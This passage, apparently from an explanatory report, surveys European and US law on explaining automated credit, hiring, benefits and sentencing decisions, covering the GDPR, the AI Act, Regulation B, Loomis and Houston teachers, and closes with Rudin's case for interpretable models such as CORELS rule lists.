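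Paragraph 62 suggests that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell soon after denying that the GDPR gave a right to explanation. Glenn Rodríguez needed this kind of explanation to learn whether correcting the wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment would have changed the result.

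In paragraphs 63 to 65, the Court addresses the mismatch between the two assessments. CK's ordinary right of access lets her check that her data are correct. It also entitles her to see the profile the agency made for the phone company, if the agency did not send it to her. The agency must also explain how it reached the actual result and why that result differed from the one it sent her. The Court restates the general rule as its answer in paragraph 66.

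The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithful explanations. Dana's second lender would have trouble meeting that requirement, because its formula gave her debts as the reason when payday-loan repayments had raised her score. A judge would still need a way to discover the mistake. CK discovered the one in her case only because the explanation she received contradicted the refusal, while Dana's explanation looked consistent with her refusal.

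### Trade secrets

The expert's list raised two further problems. The formula might be a trade secret, and the comparison scores belonged to other people. Under the GDPR, access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets, but a company must not withhold all information on those grounds.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a country cannot fix the result in advance.

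CK may therefore never see the formula, but the agency cannot withhold it from the judge who decides whether the agency's explanation is true. This is stronger protection than defendants had against COMPAS, but it is slow. In this dispute over a €10 contract, more than five years passed between the first judgment in CK's favor and the Court's answer.

### Loans that a human refuses

The GDPR's main weakness is that its rules on automated decisions cover only those a computer makes alone, or nearly so. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, has no such limit. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. It covers Dana even if a loan officer looked at her score, considered her other circumstances and then refused her.

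A loan applicant can demand that a person at the lender intervene. This right includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must provide the explanation, so a bank that buys scores from an agency will need to learn enough about them to explain them.

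The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. An ordinary phone service contract like CK's is not a credit agreement, so she would still have to rely on the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and the postponement

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses in its Annex III, including judging creditworthiness, screening job applicants, deciding on public benefits and assessing whether a person will reoffend. Article 86 gives a right to explanation to people affected by a decision that an organization makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

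Article 86 entitles the person to less explanation than the GDPR does. The organization must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer could perhaps comply by explaining that it used a match score for the first selection and that the applicant lacked two required skills, without explaining how the model got from the résumé to the score. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. The table marks cases where another law does as "Covered elsewhere".

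| Decision | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone refuses a consumer loan | Yes | Yes | Covered elsewhere |
| A loan officer refuses it after weighing a score and other facts | Probably not | Yes | Covered elsewhere |
| A phone company refuses a contract because of an agency's score | Yes | No | Covered elsewhere |
| A recruiter rejects an applicant after weighing a match score and other facts | Probably not | No | Yes |

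In July 2026, just before most of the AI Act was due to apply, the European Union postponed many of the Act's duties through Regulation 2026/1744 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, the rules on which systems count as high-risk and the main duties of the companies that build and use them (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

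Article 86 still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. It belongs to Chapter IX, and the amending regulation changes nothing between Articles 77 and 95. The regulation's new timetable does not mention Article 86 either. In *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the law firm Steptoe also takes the general view that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates.

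It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rule that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk. A company could argue that no hiring or credit system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. A rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

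A second obstacle, the exemption for older systems, could last longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators, including the banks and employers that use it, only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a bank keep an old scoring model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. But the rule's stated purpose in the regulation is mostly to spare suppliers new certification, which is some reason to read it more narrowly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

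### Dutch cases and a Spanish decree

Public pressure for transparency in Europe came largely from how governments looked for fraud. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labor fraud, and the authorities used it in poor neighborhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared people would adapt their behavior to them. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. The people SyRI flagged could not defend themselves because they did not know why they had been flagged.

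In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded money back, often ruinous amounts. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The tax authority had used a risk model to help choose which applications to examine, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority for using nationality in a discriminatory way. The model was only part of the cause, since officials and courts also applied the repayment rules extremely harshly.

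In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in 2020, when a human rights group complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber's software had suspended some accounts on suspicion of fraud and had suspended or permanently closed others over low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions, which cut off the drivers' income from the platform.

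According to Sterling's August 2026 Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and plans to appeal. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The regulator's deputy chair objected to the automation itself, saying that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" with such consequences. Article 22 would restrict an easily understood rule, such as closing every account below a certain average rating, as much as it would a black box.

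Spain has gone furthest in requiring employers to tell workers about these systems before a dispute arises. A 2021 law gave works councils the right to learn the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021). Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October 2026, also requires employers to tell each employee in writing that such a system exists (Rijo, 2026). If the system feeds into decisions on matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, the employer must also explain its criteria and operating rules.

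New employees must receive this information before they start work. Existing staff can request it, and employers have 30 days to reply, according to the labor ministry's announcement, *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información de las condiciones* (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, 2026). Rijo specifies that these are working days. The decree may be open to challenge. According to El Derecho's legal commentary, *Nuevas obligaciones de información laboral* (2026), the underlying statute lets the government set the terms and deadlines for informing workers, and the clause on algorithms is the clearest case in which the decree may have exceeded that power.

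### Whether any of this requires an interpretable model

None of these laws requires a lender or employer to use an interpretable model. The GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 require explanations, and the Spanish decree requires information about rules and criteria. When the Court of Justice held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, it assumed that companies may keep using complex models.

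Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretable models. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but the article does not prescribe a type of model. This duty is among those postponed, and it protects the bank or employer more directly than the applicant. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to "interpretation tools and methods", so the legislators evidently expected some users to rely on after-the-fact explanations.

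The law makes interpretable models easier to defend. Dana's first lender can meet the duty to explain by showing her its table. If the lender's staff wrote the table's rules entirely by hand, the AI Act may not cover it, because the Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to include such rules. The second lender must be ready to show a judge that its explanation is true.

But the second lender can probably meet that duty without explaining how its black-box model works internally. It could rerun the model with Dana's data changed and tell her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan without the payday-loan repayments. Paragraph 62 suggests that a court may accept this, although researchers disagree about how far people can rely on such statements.

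## What United States law requires

The United States has no general counterpart to the European right to an explanation. How much a rejected person can learn about the reasons depends on the kind of decision, and often on the state. Lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer refused the loan. Private employers generally do not have to give rejected applicants a reason. Criminal defendants and public employees can invoke the constitutional right to due process, but courts have disagreed about what it requires when the government relies on a secret score.

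### The reasons a lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through rules called Regulation B. A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice, usually within 30 days, and must either state the reasons in it or explain how to request them.

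The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), an advocacy group, set out the standard in an August letter to Congress. A lender's reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender may not simply answer that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

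According to the official commentary on Regulation B, disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can state "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary does not prescribe any one method for selecting the principal reasons.

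Dana's first lender could comply by copying two lines from its table: the missed payment and the debts above a third of her income. It would not have to tell her that paying off $1,500 would get her the loan. Complying is harder for her second lender, whose after-the-fact explanation blamed her debts and not her payday-loan repayments. If the lender gave that explanation in its notice, it would break the rule, even if it sincerely believed the explanation.

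The duty applies no matter how much of the decision a computer made, so it avoids the dispute over the word "solely" in the GDPR, but it covers only credit. A landlord who rejects a tenant, or a bank that refuses to open an account, comes under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, and only if the landlord or bank used a report from a consumer reporting agency. It must then name the agency and tell the person how to get a free copy of the file. As NCLC points out, it does not have to give its reasons or identify the items in the file that led to the rejection. Many courts have also held that consumers cannot sue over a missing notice under this act. The job applicants suing Eightfold rely on the same statute, so even if they win, they might not learn why an employer rejected them.

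### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". A footnote added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

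A second CFPB circular, 2023-03, warned lenders not to pick the closest match from the checklist of common reasons on Regulation B's sample form if the true reason was something else. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to describe that behavior, and "purchasing history" would be too vague. By the same logic, "bank transactions" would be a poor description of Dana's payday-loan repayments.

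On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular along with dozens of other guidance documents. NCLC lists the 2023 circular as rescinded too, and argues that the bureau withdrew the documents in bulk, not because it found fault with their reasoning.

The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary still require lenders to give accurate and specific reasons. FinRegLab (2026), a research organization that studies financial technology, told lenders in April that machine-learning models must meet the same requirement. It also advised them to validate each explanation technique in the setting where they use it, which is close to the advice in the withdrawn footnote. The withdrawal does not make a model's complexity a defense, but a lender can now argue in court that it is one without a contrary CFPB statement in force. The lender also has less reason to expect the bureau to take action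 against it. Applicants can still sue under ECOA if they can discover that the reasons they received were wrong.

### The end of disparate impact under Regulation B

An adverse action notice concerns one person, so it cannot show that a model's rejection rate is far higher for one group than for another. Until 2026, a separate part of Regulation B addressed such patterns through the doctrine of disparate impact. A lender could be liable for a neutral policy that fell more heavily on a protected group, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend itself by showing that the policy met a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet by less unequal means.

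The CFPB removed the disparate-impact doctrine from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the rule now expressly states that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact claims. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic also remains illegal, but only if the lender designed or applied the criterion intending to favor or disadvantage people based on that characteristic.

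Suppose a black-box lending model has no input for sex but approves 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women. Under the old rule, a rejected woman could start from those figures, and the lender would have had to justify its model. Its defense would have been weak if it could have used an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. Under the new rule, she has to show intent, which is difficult when nobody chose the combinations of inputs that produced the gap and the lender may not know what they are. With a short points table, she could at least see the factors and ask why each one was there.

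The change is being challenged in a lawsuit filed on May 27, 2026, in federal court in Washington, D.C. The plaintiffs are the National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy, and BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that test lenders' models for discrimination. They claim that the CFPB exceeded its authority, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog. The National Fair Housing Alliance said the rule undoes 50 years of fair lending protections. By mid-November, the CFPB had asked the court to dismiss the case, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

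The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on October 29, this time in Massachusetts. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. The plaintiffs also object to the rule's narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying and its restrictions on credit programs aimed at disadvantaged groups, according to Rouzer (2026) in NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as widening the legal battle.

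Other laws limit the effect of the change in the meantime. Cooley warns lenders that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and state fair lending laws may still impose disparate-impact liability. Fourteen attorneys general, including those of New York and California, make the same point in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that federal agencies cannot rewrite statutes or change state law. For an applicant like Dana, who wanted an ordinary personal loan, protection would therefore depend largely on which state she lives in.

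### What bank regulators said in November 2026

The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Under the new Regulation B, a proxy is illegal only if the lender intended it as one, so the federal rule no longer fully covers this risk. A refused borrower's rights also depend on how the lender got the rental history. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied the report.

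On November 4, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses a term that a September executive order introduced for artificial intelligence in general, and the framework covers ordinary uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners should adjust their scrutiny to the risks of each use. Explainability is one of many factors a bank may weigh when it classifies those risks, along with others such as the financial impact on customers and whether a decision can be reversed. The OCC acknowledges that opaque systems may make outcomes harder to explain but holds that banks' legal duties stay the same. The framework sets no enforceable standards. Earlier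 that year, the OCC (2026) rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models when it issued new guidance on model risk.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework fails to address the risk that a model will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. ECOA already requires the explanation. The audits would add more protection, because an applicant alone has little chance of discovering that a plausible reason is false.

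### New York City's law on hiring tools

No federal law requires employers to explain a rejection the way lenders must. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, relies instead on notice and published test results. It applies to automated tools that score, classify or recommend candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

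The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 40 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. US employment agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law, although the employer may face a discrimination suit. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

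In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because many may not use a covered tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish that decision.

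Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Perhaps most tools treat groups similarly, but an employer with a bad result can also avoid posting it by deciding that its recruiters have the final say and that the law therefore does not apply. The published audits are thus a poor guide to tools with unpublished results.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city department that enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, probably because candidates have no way to recognize a violation. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place.

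Even with full compliance, a rejected candidate could learn that a tool had assessed her and, on request, what type of data it used, but not her score or what lowered it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants who suspect that a hiring tool discriminated against them can sue. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, in federal court in California in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He had no statement of reasons, so he had to infer from details like this that software had screened him out.

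Workday answered that employers make the hiring decisions and that it only supplies the software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could still be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim but let the disparate-impact claims continue. The change to Regulation B does not affect those claims, because they rest on employment law.

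In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can choose to join. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in question, so the group could be enormous. Judge Lin found that the court could decide for all the applicants together whether Workday's recommendation system puts older people at a disadvantage, but she did not decide that question herself in the ruling.

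The case matters for transparency mainly because plaintiffs in a lawsuit can demand internal documents and data. A lawsuit is a slow and expensive substitute for the notice a refused borrower gets by mail, but it could reveal far more about the system.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado tried in 2024 to cover all these fields with one statute, SB 24-205. It would have required organizations to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, much as lenders already must. The legislature postponed it and then replaced it with SB 26-189 before it ever applied. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day that firms must start complying with California's new rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's privacy act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

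| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations covered | Any that use a covered system, including nonprofits | Businesses above certain size or data thresholds |
| Part the system must play | More than a trivial factor, and it affects the outcome | It decides without human involvement |
| Notice beforehand | That the organization uses such a system | How the system works, and the rights to opt out and get information |
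| Information after a refusal | A plain-language description of the decision, including the system's role | On request, how the system processed the person's data, its output, and how the business used it |

Both states cover lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Colorado adds insurance, essential government services and public benefits.

The second row of the table probably makes the largest practical difference. Suppose a recruiter weighs a match score against an applicant's résumé and rejects her. Colorado's law applies if the score helped decide the outcome. California's does not apply if the recruiter knew how to interpret the score, looked at the other relevant information and had the authority to decide differently. A California employer can therefore avoid the rules by training its recruiters and giving them time to review applicants properly. That may be good for applicants,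 but nobody outside the firm can easily check whether recruiters actually do the review.

A rejected person in Colorado automatically receives the description and an explanation of her rights. She can then find out how to correct wrong data behind the decision, but she can't correct a score, a prediction or an opinion. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account. This would have helped Dana, because she would have seen the payday-loan repayments in the list, but she might not have learned that they mattered more than the hundreds of other items.

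Californians have to ask for an explanation, but it should reveal more about the model, since it must cover how the system turned their information into its output. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business must also let people opt out in favor of another process or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. California's privacy act also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the rules may not apply to much of what a bank knows about its loan applicants.

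As introduced in 2026, a separate California bill, SB 947, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would need a person to check its output against other evidence. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the bill would apply to simple automatic rules as well as black boxes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar but broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025.

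### A secret score at sentencing

The Constitution also forbids government bodies from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a COMPAS score at sentencing even though its weights were secret.

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because he could not see how it was calculated. He also objected that COMPAS described groups rather than him as an individual and took his sex into account.

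The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that the score was based on public records and Loomis's own answers, both of which he had been able to check for mistakes. It accepted the use of sex because this made the predictions more accurate. It rejected the claim about individual treatment because the score had played a limited role in the sentence. The sentencing judge had other grounds and said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

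The court restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report containing a score must also include written warnings that, among other things, the weights are secret, nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and researchers had questioned in some studies whether it rates minority offenders too high.

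The argument about checking inputs is the weakest part of the decision. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, found a mistake in his answers but could not show how it had affected his score. A person can check every input and still be unable to discover an error in the formula or an unreasonable weight. The warnings have a similar flaw, since a judge who reads that a score may be too high for some groups cannot tell how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had trouble understanding how COMPAS worked, yet her colleagues had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

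### A secret rating of teachers

A federal judge in Texas reached a different conclusion the following year, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS estimates how much a teacher added to students' test results by comparing the students' progress with the progress it predicted. The district could dismiss teachers with low ratings, and at one point it aimed to remove 85 percent of those rated ineffective. SAS kept the program's code secret, even from the district.

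The teachers' expert could not reproduce the ratings from the information SAS was willing to share, and the district did not check them. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate one teacher's rating, even if it was wrong, because each rating depended on the data for all the others. Correcting one teacher's data would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone's rating.

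Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, so they might lose their jobs by mistake. He therefore refused to dismiss their due process claim before trial. He did not order SAS to publish its code. If a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." He rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions.

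The district settled the case that October, before trial, and agreed not to use such ratings to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

The two rulings differ partly because the facts differ. A Wisconsin judge sees a COMPAS score alongside much other information, whereas a low EVAAS rating could be the grounds for dismissing a teacher. The courts also disagreed about what a person must be able to check. The Wisconsin court thought checking the inputs was enough, while Judge Smith wanted the teachers to be able to test the calculation as well. His view offers better protection against mistakes but has less legal force, because *Loomis* binds Wisconsin's courts, while the Houston ruling was a single judge's pretrial decision that no other court has to follow.

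### Whether any of these rules favors an interpretable model

None of these rules requires a particular type of model. They regulate what an organization discloses, how it tests the model, or how far it may rely on the result, but they differ in most other respects. ECOA applies however much a human contributed to the refusal, while California's new rules do not apply once a qualified person reviews the output. Colorado's rules give a rejected person information about her own case, while New York City's make group averages public. A person turned down for both a loan and a job may therefore get four reasons from the bank and none from the employer.

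ECOA gives lenders the clearest incentive to choose an interpretable model, because they must give accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions and can read those reasons directly from a points table. The strength of that incentive depends on how likely someone is to check the reasons, and neither the withdrawn circulars nor the OCC's nonbinding framework has made a check more likely.

The Houston ruling comes closest to excluding a class of models, but it depends on whether people can verify the result, not on whether the model is simple. Even a one-page formula would fail if the agency kept it secret. If teachers could obtain the code and data for a complex model, they could rerun it and confirm their ratings, so the model might pass even if they could not understand why it produced those ratings.

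## The case for using only interpretable models

European and American laws let lenders, employers and courts use models that nobody can read, as long as these organizations meet certain duties to explain, test or disclose. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants stricter rules. In an article posted in 2018 and published in 2019, she argues that organizations should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start rather than explain black boxes afterward, because the explanations can misdescribe the models. Much of her article answers the usual objection that interpretable models predict less accurately.

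### The power grid and the supposed trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main claim is that complicated methods such as neural networks usually predict about as well as much simpler ones such as logistic regression when the data are structured, meaning that an analyst has prepared a table with meaningful columns. The choice of method matters far more for photographs and sound recordings, where the raw inputs are pixels or pieces of a sound wave.

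Cynthia Rudin blames the belief that more accurate models must be less interpretable partly on poor evidence. In 2016 the US military research agency DARPA illustrated this trade-off with a chart that was not based on data and had no units on its axes. More fundamentally, comparisons of methods usually keep the dataset fixed, whereas in a real project an analyst looks at a first model, notices something odd, corrects the data and tries again. An interpretable model makes oddities easier to notice, so it can lead to better predictions.

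Her main example, described in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), is a project her team began in 2007 to predict which manholes in New York City would catch fire or explode. The data included notes typed by dispatchers and records of cables from the late nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 percent, and the complicated ones did no better than logistic regression. But the team could show a logistic regression to the power company's engineers, whose comments helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

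This is Rudin's own account of one project. A team could still use a readable model to clean the data and then fit a black box to the result. Rudin replies that even after all the cleaning, the most accurate models her team found were small ones with meaningful inputs.

Her point about COMPAS and outside facts also supports using interpretable models, because a judge who can see how a model assigns points can consider a new fact without counting anything twice.

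By 2025 Rudin had tied her claim about accuracy to noise. A problem is noisy if cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes, as when two people have the same record and only one is arrested again. She writes that very small models perform about as well as black boxes on most noisy problems with structured data, because noise tends to leave many different models almost equally good. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is not a noisy problem, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and she accepts that huge neural networks dominate such problems. Hiring software fits neither description well, because a résumé is text, which favors complicated models, but whether an employer hires the applicant is a noisy outcome.

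Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, make a stronger claim about criminal justice. They say black boxes perform "predictably worse" there because the data contain many errors that only a readable model would reveal. The comparison with COMPAS below supports only the weaker claim that a readable model can do equally well.

### How CORELS finds a short rule list

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. Older programs build such models one condition at a time, taking whichever condition helps most at that moment. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced a program called CORELS that finds the best possible list. "Best" means the lowest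 value of

share of past cases the list gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* is a penalty that the user chooses. A penalty of 0.01 makes each extra rule as costly as getting 1 percent of the cases wrong. In a dataset of 6,900 people, a rule must therefore prevent at least 69 mistakes to be worth including. A smaller penalty allows longer lists.

Finding the best list is difficult because there are so many possible lists. For Broward County, Angelino and colleagues started with about 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". Order matters because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. That gives 122 × 121 × 120, or about 1.8 million, lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five. Nobody knows beforehand how many rules the best list will have. With a penalty of 0.01, it could in principle have 50, and there are about 10⁹⁹ lists of that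 length.

CORELS avoids most of this work by building lists from the top and abandoning any beginning that cannot lead to the best one. Later rules never apply to people whom an earlier rule has already classified, so they cannot correct its mistakes. Suppose the best complete list so far has an error rate and a penalty for its number of rules that add up to 0.36. If another list's first two rules already misclassify 35 percent of people, adding the penalty of 0.02 for those rules gives 0.37, and further rules can only increase this total. CORELS can therefore discard every list with that beginning, perhaps billions of them, without evaluating them.

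The program has other shortcuts. With a penalty of 0.01, it ignores any rule that decides fewer than 1 percent of cases, because such a rule could never lower the error rate by as much as the penalty it adds. When two lists begin with the same conditions in a different order, it keeps only the better beginning. Once it has examined or excluded every list, it has proved that the remaining one is the best for those conditions, that penalty and those past cases. Rudin reports that this took less than a minute for the Broward data.

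### Three rules for Broward County

One of the lists that CORELS found predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

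The last line is the default, so the model counts as having three rules.

Tom and Ruth are invented defendants. Tom is 19 and has no prior offenses. The first rule fits him, so the model predicts an arrest. Ruth is 45 and has three prior offenses. None of the rules fits her, so the model predicts no arrest. Tom's lawyer can see that Tom's age and sex alone produced the prediction and that a 19-year-old woman with the same record would have received the opposite one, and can argue that this is unfair. If a clerk had wrongly recorded a fourth offense for Ruth, she could prove that the mistake changed her result, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with his COMPAS score.

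To compare this kind of model with COMPAS, Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 people from ProPublica's data into ten groups. They fitted a list to nine groups, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this so that each group was tested once. The lists were right for 66.5 percent of people on average, and COMPAS for 66.0 percent. That difference is much smaller than the variation from one group to another.

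The comparison has some weaknesses. CORELS learned from Broward County's records, while experts designed COMPAS for general use. But random forests, which combine many decision trees, also learned from those records and did no better than CORELS. COMPAS could also use answers about work and education that CORELS did not have. The data still contained the extra reoffenders that Barenstein later found. Neither tool is very accurate, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 54 percent of the time.

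The exact rules also depended on the sample. In three of the ten rounds, CORELS added a rule that flagged people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses. Some lists would flag a 24-year-old with two prior offenses, while others that are about equally accurate would clear him. Rudin sees this kind of instability as an advantage, because experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. But if they chose a version that flags him, the 24-year-old might reasonably ask why. Angelino and colleagues offer the lists as examples and do not recommend that courts adopt them.

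### Points tables with whole-number weights

People have long designed points tables by hand, but a computer can also derive one from data. RiskSLIM, a program by Berk Ustun and Rudin, gives each characteristic a whole-number weight from −10 to 10. It looks for the weights that best match predicted risks to past outcomes, with a penalty for each nonzero weight, so most characteristics drop out of the table.

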